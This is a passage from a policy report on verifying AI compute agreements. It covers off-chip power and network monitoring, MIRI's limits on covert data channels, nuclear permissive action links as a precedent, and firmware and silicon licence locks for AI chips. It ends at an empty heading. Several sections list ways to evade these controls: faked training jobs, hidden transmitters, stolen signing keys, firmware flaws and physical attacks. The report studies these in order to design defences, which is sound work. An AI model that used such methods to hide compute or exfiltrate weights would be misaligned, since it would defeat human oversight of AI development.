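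Analogue sensors avoid that difficulty because they measure how hard the chips are working. The controller adds up the computation in the declared jobs and compares it with an estimate based on power readings. The estimate is imprecise, and the permitted error grows with the size of the fleet. With a hypothetical margin of 10%, the owner of 160,000 accelerators could hide work for 16,000 of them, as many as Meta used to train Llama 3. Baker and colleagues accept that off-chip monitoring suits agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing. Even a small share becomes harder to tolerate as developers learn to build equally capable models with less computation.

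The governed party could also declare a fake job to hide its real one. Re-running samples would expose a crude fake, but someone might design code or data to produce the expected results without doing the declared work. Possible defences include making the operator train on data in a random order it could not plan for. Researchers have done only limited testing of these defences.

The three layers that rely on people need much less preparation. Many people would have to keep quiet about a secret project of this size. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft staff. But a government could restrict the work to a small, loyal group, and Baker and colleagues expect automation to reduce the number of people who need to know.

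Estimates of how long the technical layers would take are hard to reconcile. Harack and colleagues say that off-chip devices could be designed, built and deployed in as little as several months of focused work, compared with several years for new on-chip features. The shorter estimate can hardly cover a complete system, since they also say that rules on data-centre computing cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues expect the on-chip and off-chip layers to remain open to circumvention until research makes substantial progress. As of early 2025, they found little or no work on most of the specific problems they list.

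### Keeping data from going round the taps

A tap is useless if the operator can send data by another route. MIRI studied this problem by assuming that the operator is a covert adversary that owns the building, may have hidden equipment inside the servers and will cheat if it expects to get away with it. Unlike in ordinary cybersecurity, where the defender has to stop every attack, the defender here needs to catch the operator only once, so each extra chance of discovery helps.

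MIRI also gives up on blocking every hidden signal. It would tolerate leaks of a few kilobits per second, because a large AI model would take a long time to move at that rate. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 560 billion bits if each parameter fills one byte. Moving it at 5 kilobits per second would take more than three years.

| Hidden data rate | Time to move the model |
|---|---|
| 1 kbps | 18 years |
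| 5 kbps | 3.5 years |
| 100 kbps | 65 days |
| 5 megabits per second | 31 hours |
| 1 gigabit per second | 9 minutes |

The defence relies on a standard result in information theory, the Shannon–Hartley theorem. The highest rate at which a channel can carry data is

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

where B is the width of the frequency band, S the strength of the signal and N the strength of the noise. The controller can reduce S by inspecting for hidden transmitters and by putting barriers in the signal's way. It can increase N by generating interference. If only the controller knows the pattern of the interference, its own sensors can subtract the pattern and go on listening for anything suspicious. To hold a band one gigahertz wide to 1 kbps, the controller has to keep the signal about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise.

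A few kilobits per second could still be useful to a cheat. The limit has to apply to the whole site, because 100 pods that each leaked a different part of the model at 5 kbps could move all of it in 13 days. Text is also much smaller than a model, so an undeclared model already inside a pod could send out about 600 characters a second at 5 kbps. MIRI considers such rates useless for the usual way of training one model across several sites and borderline useless for secretly running a model across them. MIRI also proposes regular memory wipes, which would force the operator to bring any undeclared model back in through the same slow channel.

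MIRI's estimate that the eight-rack enclosure would cost under 1% of the cluster's price covers the parts for these defences and assumes mass production for AI clusters worldwide. Filters for the power cables are probably the most expensive item, and their price at that scale is uncertain because manufacturers now make most of them by hand to order.

The estimate appears to leave out the taps. On clusters that train large models, MIRI might also route every fibre link through equipment supplied by the controller, which would cost a single-digit percentage of the price of the servers. For eight racks worth $32 million, each percentage point would add about $320,000. At 5%, the bill would reach the amount Petrie and Aarne guess developers would accept under regulation.

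No one had yet built the design when MIRI released its three-week study in May 2026. The theorem limits how much information a signal of known strength can carry, but only an attack on a working prototype would show whether inspectors can hold hidden signals to that strength in a real data centre.

### Access, delay and removal

Off-chip monitoring needs physical access for as long as the agreement lasts, because someone has to guard the taps, check the enclosures and make unannounced inspections. The monitors also worry the governed party, because they could contain hidden equipment for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues suggest simple, published designs that both sides use, with teardowns of random samples and physical limits on how much data the devices can send. The neutral data centre raises the same worry on a larger scale because it would hold both sides' secrets. Harack and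 colleagues know of no public solution that would make such a site secure against the most capable states.

The taps also detect violations but do not prevent them. Harack and colleagues note that the controller will want quick checks, while the governed party may prefer to wait until its records are less sensitive. If the trusted machine received records every three months, a two-month training run could finish before anyone examined it. A monitor could instead control a lock that stops the racks when a check fails or does not arrive. That would prevent some violations, but it would carry the same risk of a hostile shutdown as any licensing lock.

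The governed party can also remove the monitors, and its accelerators would work just as well without them. The usual reply is that the controller would notice at once that the commitments had stopped, and could presume a violation. That works against an operator that wants to cheat in secret and keep the benefits of the agreement. If a state leaves openly, removal gives only a warning, as North Korea's cut seals did, and other governments would have to respond before the state had finished what it wanted the chips for.

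Harack and colleagues suggest that states keep some of their AI chips in neutral countries and gradually increase the share in step with one another, so that each would lose more by leaving. A state with 100,000 chips at home and 50,000 abroad could lose a third of its computing power on the day it left, but it could keep using the other two-thirds without any monitoring.

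## Nuclear weapons: from mechanical locks to coded switches

In the early 1960s the United States began fitting locks to the nuclear weapons it kept at its allies' bases. Some of the first were ordinary combination locks. Engineers then put coded switches inside the weapons. These switches, called permissive action links (PALs), keep a weapon from working until someone enters the right code. Unlike the locked racks and monitors proposed for AI chips, PALs have been in service for decades. Declassified papers show what they cost and why the military disliked them.

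### Why the United States wanted locks

By 1960 American nuclear weapons stood ready at bases across NATO. They were supposed to stay in American custody, but some were already on allied aircraft. Members of the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured the bases late that year. By one account, they found a foreign pilot in the cockpit of a nuclear-armed aircraft, with one 18-year-old American sentry to stop him from taking off without orders. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot, but Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist travelling with the committee, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

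The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1961) sent its findings to President Kennedy in February. Its chairman, Chet Holifield, later called American custody a token in a closed hearing (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, *Executive Session*, 1962). He worried about spies and saboteurs in countries with unstable governments, and about rebel officers seizing the weapons. One base relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach NATO's commander in Paris.

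According to the National Security Archive, Kennedy stopped sending weapons to allied forces until plans for locks were under way. By 1 May 1962, the date of the *White House Briefing for Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* (1962), he had decided to resume sending them.

### Kennedy's order

The coded switch began as a safety device. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, tells its history from inside Sandia, the laboratory that engineers much of an American nuclear weapon apart from its explosive core. Missile warheads could use sensors that detected the conditions of flight, but demolition charges could not, because soldiers put them in place by hand. Don Wilkes, a Sandia engineer, invented a switch that responded to a particular series of electrical pulses from outside the weapon. Agnew learned of it at a briefing in 1960 and, after touring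 the bases, saw that it could also keep allies from using a weapon without permission. The pulses were a code, though not a cryptographic one. Sandia called the device a "prescribed action link" until the military insisted on "permissive action link".

In May 1962 Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, listed four possible aims for the locks, each technically harder to achieve than the one before. His memorandum is attached to the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (NSAM 160, 1962).

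1. Stop a mentally ill individual from using a weapon.
2. Meet the legal and political requirements for American control.
3. Prevent unauthorised use by American or allied troops during high tension or combat.
4. Make a weapon useless to an organised group or foreign power that seizes it.

Wiesner thought existing safeguards already met the first aim at least in part, and that the available locks would help further. He also expected the locks to deter unauthorised use by troops. They could not fully meet the fourth aim, which required a tamper-responsive weapon, one that would destroy itself if someone tried to bypass the lock.

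The plan combined controls inside and outside the weapon. Most bombs and longer-range missile warheads would get an electromechanical lock that needed a preset number. Some bombs could not easily take one, so as a stopgap a mechanical combination lock would cover the socket for an arming plug, which the weapon needed to work. Troops would keep the plugs for these bombs, and for short-range missiles and artillery shells, in self-destructing safes. The plan had no lock for the Davy Crockett, a battlefield missile so small that fitting one was particularly difficult.

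Wiesner gave Kennedy five options, and the White House papers include estimates for each:

| Option | Weapons covered | Completion | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy, and bombs for allied aircraft on alert | June 1963 | $2.9 million |
| II | All weapons assigned to allied forces, except those for British systems based in Britain | October 1963 | $8.1 million |
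| III | Option II plus those British systems | December 1963 | $10.2 million |
| IV | Allied weapons and American weapons committed to NATO, except those on American systems based in Britain | March 1964 | $15.2 million |
| V | Allied and American weapons, including those in Britain and on aircraft carriers in European waters | August 1964 | $23.4 million |

Kennedy chose option V on 6 June 1962 and ordered urgent research into more advanced locks. Option V cost $13.2 million more than option III, so over half the money went towards putting locks on American-held weapons. The following March, the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the work top priority.

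### The fear of a lock that would not open

General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, accepted that locks were useful where foreigners might get hold of a weapon. But he told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in September 1962 that a device rushed into service could in effect disarm its owner. Communications would be unreliable in a nuclear war, he argued, and American troops might be unable to use their own weapons if an explosion had destroyed the headquarters that held the code. Holifield also thought Kennedy's order went too far, especially for weapons on American ships.

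Wiesner had already answered this objection in May. Any level of command could hold the code, including the American officer guarding the weapon. If headquarters released the code to that officer in a crisis, the weapon would be as ready for use as one without a lock. Presidential control already required a way to send an order to fire, and in the simplest arrangement the code could be sent the same way. He did not expect such a simple device to make the weapons less reliable.

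This reply deals with the danger of a broken link but gives up part of the protection. An officer who has the code can use the weapon without further permission, which Wiesner wanted the locks to prevent during high tension. The lock would still stop an ally who did not have the code. A controller of AI chips would make the same compromise by leaving emergency permits with someone at the data centre.

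The military eventually saw an advantage in the locks. Commanders could spread weapons out in a crisis, making them harder for an enemy to destroy or capture, without giving up control over their use. But Stevens recalls that the early equipment's batteries and chargers were unreliable, and that two Sandia engineers had to help troops in the field and calm some of their "extreme resentment".

### Longer codes and fewer guesses

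An attacker can defeat a coded lock by finding the code or by bypassing the lock. Sandia sent an early version to the National Security Agency, the US codebreaking service, whose staff failed to find the code in about two weeks. John Kane, an engineer in the same Sandia division as the inventor, then succeeded. Stevens suggests that detailed knowledge of small switches may have mattered more than independence from the design team. Sandia later assigned its own staff to attack new designs and hired outside firms to do the same between 1963 and 1965.

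Later locks made guessing harder. The first electromechanical model took a four-digit code, and later ones took six and then twelve digits. A code of n digits has 10ⁿ possible values, so an attacker allowed k different guesses has a k/10ⁿ chance of finding it. The table uses two invented numbers: ten seconds per guess and, in the last column, a limit of five guesses.

| Digits | Possible codes | Time to try them all | Chance of success in five guesses |
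|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10,000 | 28 hours | 1 in 2,000 |
| 6 | 1 million | 116 days | 1 in 200,000 |
| 12 | 1 trillion | 317,000 years | 1 in 200 billion |

On these numbers, someone alone with a four-digit lock for a weekend could open it if guesses were unlimited. With the limit, that person would almost certainly fail and might disable the weapon. A disabled weapon had to go back to the factory, so the limit also gave a saboteur a way to put weapons out of action.

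Some later models accepted several codes, so commanders could unlock chosen groups of weapons with one message. Other codes were for training or disabling the weapon.

Bypassing the lock was the harder threat to counter. Designers knew that someone with access and technical knowledge could get round the earliest switches fairly easily, so they put later ones deep inside the weapon and added a protective skin that would disable the weapon if anyone broke through. By 1987 some analysts believed that even a national weapons laboratory with a full set of drawings could not detonate such a weapon without the code. Outsiders cannot check this claim because the designs are secret. Published accounts mention cryptographic techniques in the newest locks but do not explain them.

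### A retrofit that took much longer than planned

Sandia could design new locks faster than the armed forces adopted them. By the end of 1965 it had finished its advanced projects and set the technology aside until a customer wanted it. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) had already postponed a decision on locks for the main American land-based missile until a feasibility study was ready.

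Kennedy's plan called for every weapon covered by option V to have a lock by August 1964. But in 1974, during a conflict between two NATO members (presumably Greece and Turkey), the US defence secretary learned that many battlefield nuclear weapons still had none. Installing them took two more years. Even in 1981, mechanical locks secured about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe, although Wiesner had recommended them only as a temporary measure for some bombs.

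A lock also depends on the people who set the code. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that the unlock code at American missile silos had once been eight zeros. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist who has studied PALs through declassified records, objects in *The secret code is 00000000* (2004) that Blair confuses PALs with other systems for controlling the use of weapons. If Blair is right about the zeros, the silos had a working lock with a code that everyone knew, even if it was not a PAL.

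### Britain trusts its officers

Britain decided against PALs for its own weapons. In 1966 its chief scientific adviser, Solly Zuckerman, told the defence secretary that the government needed "ironclad" control. The Royal Navy replied that it would be "invidious" to suggest that its officers might disobey clear orders. According to *British nukes were protected by bike locks*, a 2007 BBC story, neither the navy nor the air force installed coded locks. The air force's bombs had a simple key, like one for a bicycle lock, until they were withdrawn in 1998.

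Most of the protection for British nuclear weapons was procedural, according to Schneier's *British Nuclear Security Kind of Slipshod* (2007). The prime minister could authorise their release. The Nautilus Institute's *United Kingdom* explains that named deputies could also do so, as could an air force commander in extreme circumstances. After the BBC story, the defence ministry defended its safeguards, but submarine commanders could still in theory launch without a code from the prime minister's office, according to AFP's *Britain defends nuclear safeguards after BBC report* (2007).

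Britain had less reason than the United States to want locks, because its own forces guarded its weapons. It had no foreign custodian to restrain, only a possible rogue officer. The US Navy also did without PALs at sea for many years, relying on procedures that involved several keys and much of a submarine's crew.

### Ukraine holds the weapons and Moscow commands them

Ukraine faced the opposite problem after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. It had the weapons on its territory but not the authority to launch them. There were 176 intercontinental missiles with 1,240 warheads, and 44 long-range bombers (Budjeryn, 2022, *Proliferation and Succession*). On 25 December 1991 the last Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, gave Russian president Boris Yeltsin his briefcase for authorising a nuclear strike (Budjeryn and Sinovets, 2018, *Denuclearization Again?*). Command lines ran directly from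 Moscow to the missile units, bypassing Ukraine's government.

According to an official American history quoted by the Cato Institute, the preplanned launch codes were in the rocket army's underground command centres, while the authority to launch was in Moscow. Some of the codes may therefore have been on Ukrainian soil, but Ukraine still needed Moscow's permission or a way round the controls. By mid-1993 many of the rocket units, including some that guarded warheads, had sworn loyalty to Ukraine. Ukraine now had the time and physical access that Wiesner had worried about in 1962.

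How quickly Ukraine could have gained control is uncertain. Time magazine reported at the time that senior Russian officers expected the Ukrainians to break the codes in six months to a year. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's nukeless fate* cites an estimate by unnamed Western analysts of 12 to 18 months for complete operational control. The Belfer Center at Harvard says Ukraine had the scientific and technical capacity to develop the missing parts of a weapons programme in "a relatively short time".

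Mariana Budjeryn, who has written a history of Ukraine's disarmament, is more cautious about what control would have achieved. She told Giacomo (2022), in *When Ukraine Traded Nuclear Weapons for Security Assurances*, that Ukraine could technically have established control "with some effort", but she gave no timetable. She also said Russian voices had encouraged the West to see Ukraine's claims as a plan to become a nuclear power, which is a reason to be wary of the Russian officers' estimate. Ukraine never completed the attempt, so nobody knows which estimate was closest.

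Control of the launch system alone would not have given Ukraine a useful arsenal. The missiles had ranges of 10,000 kilometres or more, so they were poorly suited to threatening a neighbour. Ukraine had factories for missiles but not for warheads, and would have needed costly new facilities to maintain and replace the warheads. Budjeryn found that few Ukrainian politicians wanted to keep the weapons as a deterrent. In July 1990, before independence, parliament had declared that Ukraine intended to become a non-nuclear state. One reason was the Chernobyl disaster. Another, as Lawfare's *Ukraine's Nuclear Moment* explains, was that Ukraine could not be fully sovereign while Moscow commanded weapons on its territory.

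Ukraine therefore bargained over ownership. Its leaders argued that they had inherited the weapons as much as Russia had and deserved compensation for giving them up. In January 1994 the presidents of Ukraine, Russia and the United States agreed that the warheads would go to Russia for dismantling and that Ukraine would receive fuel for its nuclear power plants in return. The United States underwrote the deal. That December, in the Budapest Memorandum, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders. Ukraine had wanted stronger guarantees. The memorandum was not legally binding, and it required the parties to consult but set no penalty for breaking it.

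The launch controls probably weakened Ukraine's position, because it could not make an immediate nuclear threat. But other governments still had a reason to offer it something, because it might eventually gain control. *Book Forum* (2025) describes how Washington gave extremely high priority to preventing any increase in the number of nuclear states. The controls gave the negotiators time, but could not guarantee what Ukraine received in exchange. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Budjeryn still thinks Ukraine was right to disarm, and blames Western governments for attaching too little importance to the memorandum afterwards.

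A state leaving an AI agreement would be worse off in Ukraine's position than in North Korea's. North Korea restarted its reactor within about two months, while Ukraine could have needed six to eighteen months to gain control of the nuclear weapons on its territory, if the estimates are roughly right.

### Few weapons, many chips

Nuclear locks protect far fewer devices than chip controls would have to. Nvidia shipped about 4 million accelerators to data centres in 2023, more than 3,000 times the number of warheads on Ukraine's missiles. A single stolen warhead could be catastrophic, so its lock must withstand an attacker willing to spend millions on it. A chip lock doesn't have to withstand that much spending, because it only has to make unlocking a chip more expensive than buying an uncontrolled one. But a cheap attack that works on every copy of the lock could unlock millions of chips.

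Soldiers also guard nuclear weapons, so a permissive action link (PAL) may only need to block the use of a stolen weapon until they recapture it. The owner of a data centre, by contrast, can study its chips in private for years. Ukraine is the closer parallel because it already had the weapons it wanted to control.

Chips also have to work every day, while a nuclear weapon can spend its whole life in storage. If faulty locks stopped one chip in 10,000 each day, 400 of those 4 million accelerators would fail daily. Commanders could tolerate awkward codes and heavy battery packs because they rarely needed to unlock a weapon, but a cloud company would lose customers if its locks caused similar trouble.

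The American government was also the only customer for its own weapons, so it could order the locks without worrying about sales. Its allies had less choice than a chip buyer has, but Lemnitzer told the Joint Committee that countries wanting their own nuclear forces might one day turn to Britain or France, and that the United States would then have less control than it was used to.

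## Operating licences in firmware and in silicon

A chip with an operating licence would need permission repeatedly, because each licence covers a limited amount of computing, whereas a nuclear weapon with a permissive action link needs a code only when someone wants to use it. Three of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include licences of this kind, enforced by firmware.

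Ansari reviewed the public literature in April 2026 and placed licence-based off-switches and on-chip meters for AI chips among the mechanisms that look technically plausible but have no working prototype. Many of the parts are already in everyday use, however. Intel, for example, sells processors with functions that stay locked until the customer buys a licence.

### How a firmware licence would work

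Petrie set out the simplest design, which he calls offline licensing, in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*. The chip needs no internet connection, and its owner could request licences by email.

A licence is a small file that holds the chip's identity number, a serial number for the licence itself, and the number of clock cycles it allows. (A clock cycle is the basic time step of a chip.) The regulator signs the file with a private key. The matching public key is in the chip's firmware, which the maker has signed, so the owner cannot swap in a different key. The check then runs as follows:

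1. At start-up the chip confirms that its firmware carries the maker's signature.
2. The firmware looks in memory for a licence with a valid signature, the right identity number and a sensible allowance. The serial number must be higher than that of any licence the chip has used before.
3. If there is no such licence, the chip sends an error message and refuses to compute.
4. If there is one, the chip records the serial number and adds the allowance to a meter.
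5. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero the chip halts and looks for another licence.

The identity number stops an owner from copying one licence onto thousands of chips, and the serial number stops the owner from using it twice. But the serial number works only if the chip can store the last one where the owner cannot change it. For chips without such memory, the paper proposes that the chip generate a random number at each start-up. The owner sends this number to the regulator, who signs a licence valid only for that number. Old licences are then useless, but the owner has to contact the regulator after every restart.

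Clock cycles are easy to count and closely track how long a chip has been on, but they don't measure what it was doing. This licence is therefore better suited to a rule about who may use a chip than to a rule about what they may train. O'Gara and colleagues list other things a meter could count, including energy, arithmetic operations, and data sent to memory or to other chips. Counting several at once would also make a tampered meter easier to spot, because the readings would no longer be consistent.

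A chip doesn't have to stop completely when its licence runs out. Ansari describes a scheme from the research organisation RAND in which the chip would fall to 1% of its normal performance. That would let an owner save work and run diagnostics, but it would also leave the owner of a million chips with the computing power of 10,000.

### A licence for a large cluster

The example licence in Petrie's paper allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles. If a chip runs at 2 billion cycles a second, it uses up the licence in

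10¹⁵ ÷ (2 × 10⁹) = 500,000 seconds

or about 5.8 days. A cluster of 16,000 chips, the size Meta used to train Llama 3, would need 16,000 licences every 5.8 days. Over 54 days, the part of Meta's run for which it counted the stops, each chip would need ten, which makes 160,000 small files. Signing them is little work for a computer. Even with 4 million chips to license, the regulator would sign only about eight licences a second.

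Repairs and restarts complicate this, because a chip loses the rest of its licence when it loses power. Meta's run stopped 466 times in those 54 days, or about once every 2.8 hours. If technicians had switched every chip off and on at each stop, the cluster would have needed about 7.5 million licences. Operators can usually restart the software without cutting the power, so the true number would be far lower, but they would still want spare licences.

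Spare licences weaken the regulator's control over the chips. Without them, every chip would stop within 5.8 days of the regulator's last signature, and a training run that needs all the chips to work in sync would probably fail sooner. With ten spare licences per chip, the cluster could run for another 58 days. The paper suggests that regulators withhold new licences until the chip attests that it has used the old ones.

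### What existing chips need

An existing chip could support this design if it has firmware verification, rollback protection (which blocks older firmware releases), and secure memory that keeps its contents without power and that the owner cannot rewrite.

Nvidia's public documents suggest that its H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, has all three. Petrie roughly estimates that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six, and that deployment could follow within a year. He says the details needed for a better estimate are not public.

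The amount of free secure memory limits how short each licence can be. The most secure place to record used licences is a set of one-way electronic fuses, which may have only tens or hundreds of unused bits. If a chip had 100 left and each licence used one, 5.8-day licences would use them all in 19 months. To last five years, each licence would have to cover at least 18 days, and the regulator would have to wait up to 18 days for a chip to stop.

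Petrie also thinks the regulator should decide who gets a licence, because a chip maker might approve customers to avoid bad publicity. The maker's existing servers could still deliver the licence files. Each licence names a single chip, so if inspectors find 50 chips missing from a data centre, the regulator can stop licensing those 50 and leave the rest running.

### Ways round the firmware

The weak points differ mainly in the access an attacker needs and in how far one success would spread.

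| Weak point | Access needed | Cost and scale | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator's or maker's signing key | An insider or a break-in at the key holder | One theft could free every chip that trusts the key | Several regulators sign each licence; strict protection of the maker's key |
| Flaw in a signed firmware release | Ordinary control of the machine | One costly discovery, then very little per chip | Outside testing, rewards for reporting flaws, updates that block the old release |
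| Saved licences | None beyond normal ownership | Cheap, but lasts only as long as the stock | Attestation that earlier licences have been used |
| Physical interference with the chip | The chip itself, specialist staff and possibly expensive equipment | Work on every chip, with some risk of ruining it | Several meters, tamper-evident packaging, surprise inspections |

If an owner never installs the corrected firmware, the minimum version number stored in the chip never rises, and the chip will accept the flawed release indefinitely. The regulator can prevent this by refusing to renew the chip's licences when they run out, unless the flaw lets the owner skip the licence check altogether.

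Petrie accepts that firmware alone cannot stop physical attacks. His hope is that they would be expensive and hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. How expensive they would have to be depends on the alternative. In an invented example, it costs $20 million to develop a physical attack and $5,000 to apply it to each chip, and an uncontrolled chip costs $30,000 on the black market. The attack becomes the cheaper choice above

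$20 million ÷ ($30,000 − $5,000) = 800 chips.

A smuggler with 500 controlled chips would do better to buy uncontrolled ones than to break the licensing. For a cluster of 16,000 chips, the attack would cost $100 million and replacing the chips would cost $480 million. If attacks cost this much, firmware licences would deal with small thefts but would hardly restrain a state or a large company. No one has measured the real costs, because there is no finished system to attack.

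### Intel's paid features and Nvidia's mining limiter

Chip makers have locked functions on their own products for commercial reasons. O'Gara and colleagues cite one such system already in use, Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy a licence to unlock certain processor functions. It suggests that signed permissions can work on hardware in customers' hands. But Intel's customers gain something from the licence, and cheating would get them only an extra feature, whereas cheating under an AI licensing regime would unlock the whole chip.

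In 2021, Nvidia limited cryptocurrency mining on graphics cards that it wanted to sell to gamers. Miners later recovered the lost speed, at first with help from a test driver that Nvidia had released by mistake. Petrie expects licensing to be simpler to build than the mining limiter, which had to tell mining apart from other work. A licence check only has to decide whether the chip may run. That removes one source of error, but the chip maker still has to avoid releasing code that disables the control.

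Chipmakers might want such controls for commercial reasons. According to O'Gara and colleagues, some customers have connected large numbers of gaming cards to train AI models, in breach of Nvidia's terms of service. A lock that kept each product to its intended market would protect sales of the more expensive data-centre chips. Makers would have a stronger incentive if governments let them sell licensed chips to customers who cannot legally buy unlicensed ones.

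### Thousands of switches in one chip

In September 2025 Petrie proposed moving the check from firmware into the silicon and building thousands of copies of it there. Each copy is a small circuit, called a security block, that controls a piece of logic the chip needs, such as an adder or a switch that routes data.

When the chip powers on, every block's allowance is zero. Each block generates its own random number, and the owner sends the numbers to the authoriser, which returns a licence for each one. A block that receives a valid licence lets its piece of logic work until the allowance runs out. The chip is designed to stop by default because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown, shielded location.

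The random numbers are 128 bits long, so there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. Suppose a million chips, each with 10,000 blocks, receive two licences per block every day for five years. The authoriser would issue about 36 trillion licences, and the chance that a new number matches an old one would be around 1 in 10²⁵. Collecting old licences for reuse would therefore be pointless as long as the numbers are random.

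Petrie's estimate of the space required holds up. A compact circuit for checking signatures takes about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. He allows 40,000 for the whole block. For 10,000 blocks on an H100, which has 80 billion transistors, the share is

(10,000 × 40,000) ÷ 80,000,000,000 = 0.5%.

This figure is a share of the transistors, and the engineering cost could be proportionally larger. Petrie warns that scattering the blocks through a chip could complicate its layout.

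The licensing service would also have to sign many more licences than it would for firmware. Two licences per block per day for 4 million chips come to 80 billion signatures a day, or more than 900,000 a second. A redesign that let one signature cover many blocks would reduce the load. Otherwise the authoriser would need a large online signing service, whose key would be in constant use and therefore harder to protect than one kept in a vault.

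The random numbers that the chip sends out with each licence request could also worry its owner. Petrie puts their total size at about 10 kilobytes, which corresponds to roughly 600 blocks. With 10,000 blocks, the chip would send 160 kilobytes at each renewal. An inspector cannot easily tell random numbers from encrypted secrets, so the operator of an isolated data centre might see the requests as a possible leak.

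### Why an attacker must defeat every block

Petrie's design would force an attacker to succeed at thousands of separate points. If even one block stays locked, part of the chip gives wrong results or none, and the error can spoil the whole computation.

If an attacker can disable any one block with probability q, and success at one block does not affect the others, the chance of disabling all n blocks at the first attempt is qⁿ.

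| Chance of success at one block | Chance of success at all 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 99% | Practically zero |
| 99.9% | 1 in 22,000 |
| 99.99% | 37% |
| 99.999% | 90% |

A method that works 99 times out of 100 would be effective against a single firmware check but useless against 10,000 blocks.

The multiplication assumes that a failed attempt sets the attacker back. If the attacker could retry each block without harm, a method that works 99% of the time would eventually open them all. Petrie therefore wants the security transistors right beside the logic they control, so that an imprecise alteration ruins the chip. Some blocks could also contain detectors that erase the allowance when they sense interference. The most common circuit-editing tools are too coarse for the features on the latest chips, which makes it even harder to make thousands of alterations without damage.

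An attacker may not need to disable every block. Petrie says at one point that disabling a majority would be enough to use the chip. If software could route work around the parts that stay locked, an attacker might accept a partly locked chip. To prevent this, a designer would have to give the blocks control of functions that every useful program needs, and then check the layout for paths that avoid them.

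Ansari sees a different weakness in the blocks, which are spread across the whole chip with no single protected boundary around them. The main alternative, one security processor inside a tamper-responsive enclosure, is easier to harden but creates a single point of failure. Ansari prefers the enclosed processor for treaties. For domestic rules, where operators cooperate, Ansari would adapt H100s' existing performance counters, although these were designed for debugging and owners can access them through the firmware.

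### One flaw in every block

If there is an error in the way the block checks a signature, all 10,000 copies share it, and an attacker who finds it can open them all in the same way. The chance of success is then the chance that such an error exists, however many blocks there are. In the cost formula, F might be high but c would be close to zero.

A stolen signing key would have the same effect even if the chip had no flaws. The thief could sign a licence for any random number, and all 10,000 blocks would accept it.

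To guard against shared flaws, Petrie proposes mixing several designs on each chip. Some blocks could use different signature methods, including ones that should withstand future quantum computers. Others could share a secret key with the authoriser. If a chip used four designs with unrelated flaws, and an attacker had a 10% chance of finding a usable flaw in each, the chance of finding one in all four would be 1 in 10,000. In practice the flaws might well be related, since the same engineers would probably use the same tools for all four designs.

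Another kind of block would need no cryptography. It would hold 10,000 secret bits that the authoriser also knows, and each licence would have to include 50 of them, chosen by the block. After 100 licences, at most half of the secret would have leaked. An attacker would then have to guess about 25 of the 50 bits, which would take around 33 million attempts, or about a year with an enforced delay of one second between attempts.

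In these variants, the blocks share secrets with the authoriser, which must keep a matching database, and anyone who copied that database could unlock the blocks. The main design instead stores only public keys on the chip, so an attacker who scans the chip finds nothing secret.

Petrie mainly considers an attack by a secret private project with $1 billion to spend and 10,000 or more chips to unlock. At $30,000 a chip, $1 billion would buy about 33,000 uncontrolled chips, so an attack at that price makes sense only for a larger fleet or for a buyer who can't get uncontrolled chips. He treats a state that openly attacks its own chips as a more ambitious test, because it could ruin many chips while learning to unlock them and might know of unpublished weaknesses in the cryptography.

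### Four ways to install a control

Petrie and Aarne compare four ways to add controls to AI hardware.

| Route | Whose help it needs | Time | Chips it can reach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Operator; others can write it | Shortest | Existing chips with attestation | Operator can run other software |
| Firmware | Maker of the component, who signs the code | About a year for a basic licence check | Existing chips with the right security features | Physical attacks and firmware flaws |
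| Retrofitted hardware | Operator and component makers | Between firmware and new silicon | Many existing servers | Owner may be able to detach it |
| New silicon | Chip designer and manufacturer | 3.7–7.9 years to displace older chips | New chips only | Slow to deploy and hard to correct |

Some retrofits don't require an enclosure round the chip. The trays of an NVL72 have eight slots for storage drives, and a monitoring device could use a free one. An operator could also replace the network card, which carries data between servers, or the plug-in module that manages the server. Amazon already fits its own network cards to NVL72 systems. The management module is easier to replace, but it is off the main data path, so an attacker could more easily feed it false readings.

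New silicon would take an estimated one to four years to design, and the new chips would then need 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older ones at the frontier of AI development. If the makers started in late 2026, they would reach that point between mid-2030 and late 2034. Petrie and Aarne wanted their system ready by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies plan to build before 2030, but new silicon can no longer meet that date. Ansari cites a slightly longer estimate of 5.5 to eight years, with 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment.

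The replacement period depends on how fast the total stock of chips grows. If the stock grows by a factor of g each year, every new chip has the control, and no chips break or are retired, the share without it after t years is 1/gᵗ.

| Years after controlled chips start shipping | Stock triples each year | Stock grows 2.5 times | Stock grows 1.5 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 40% | 67% |
| 2.7 | 5% | 8% | 33% |
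| 3.9 | 1% | 3% | 21% |

At recent growth rates, older chips without the control would be a small minority of the stock after three or four years. If growth slowed to 50% a year, they would still make up a fifth of the stock after 3.9 years.

The hardware itself looks affordable. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would tolerate added costs of 1–2% in typical conditions ($40,000–80,000 for a $4 million rack), 5% under regulation ($200,000) and 20% with strong high-level support ($800,000). A security circuit that uses 0.5% of a chip's transistors should fit within even the lowest figure. Lost working time could easily cost more, since a rack that is idle for four days a year because of licensing problems loses about 1% of its output.

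### Chips that never receive the control

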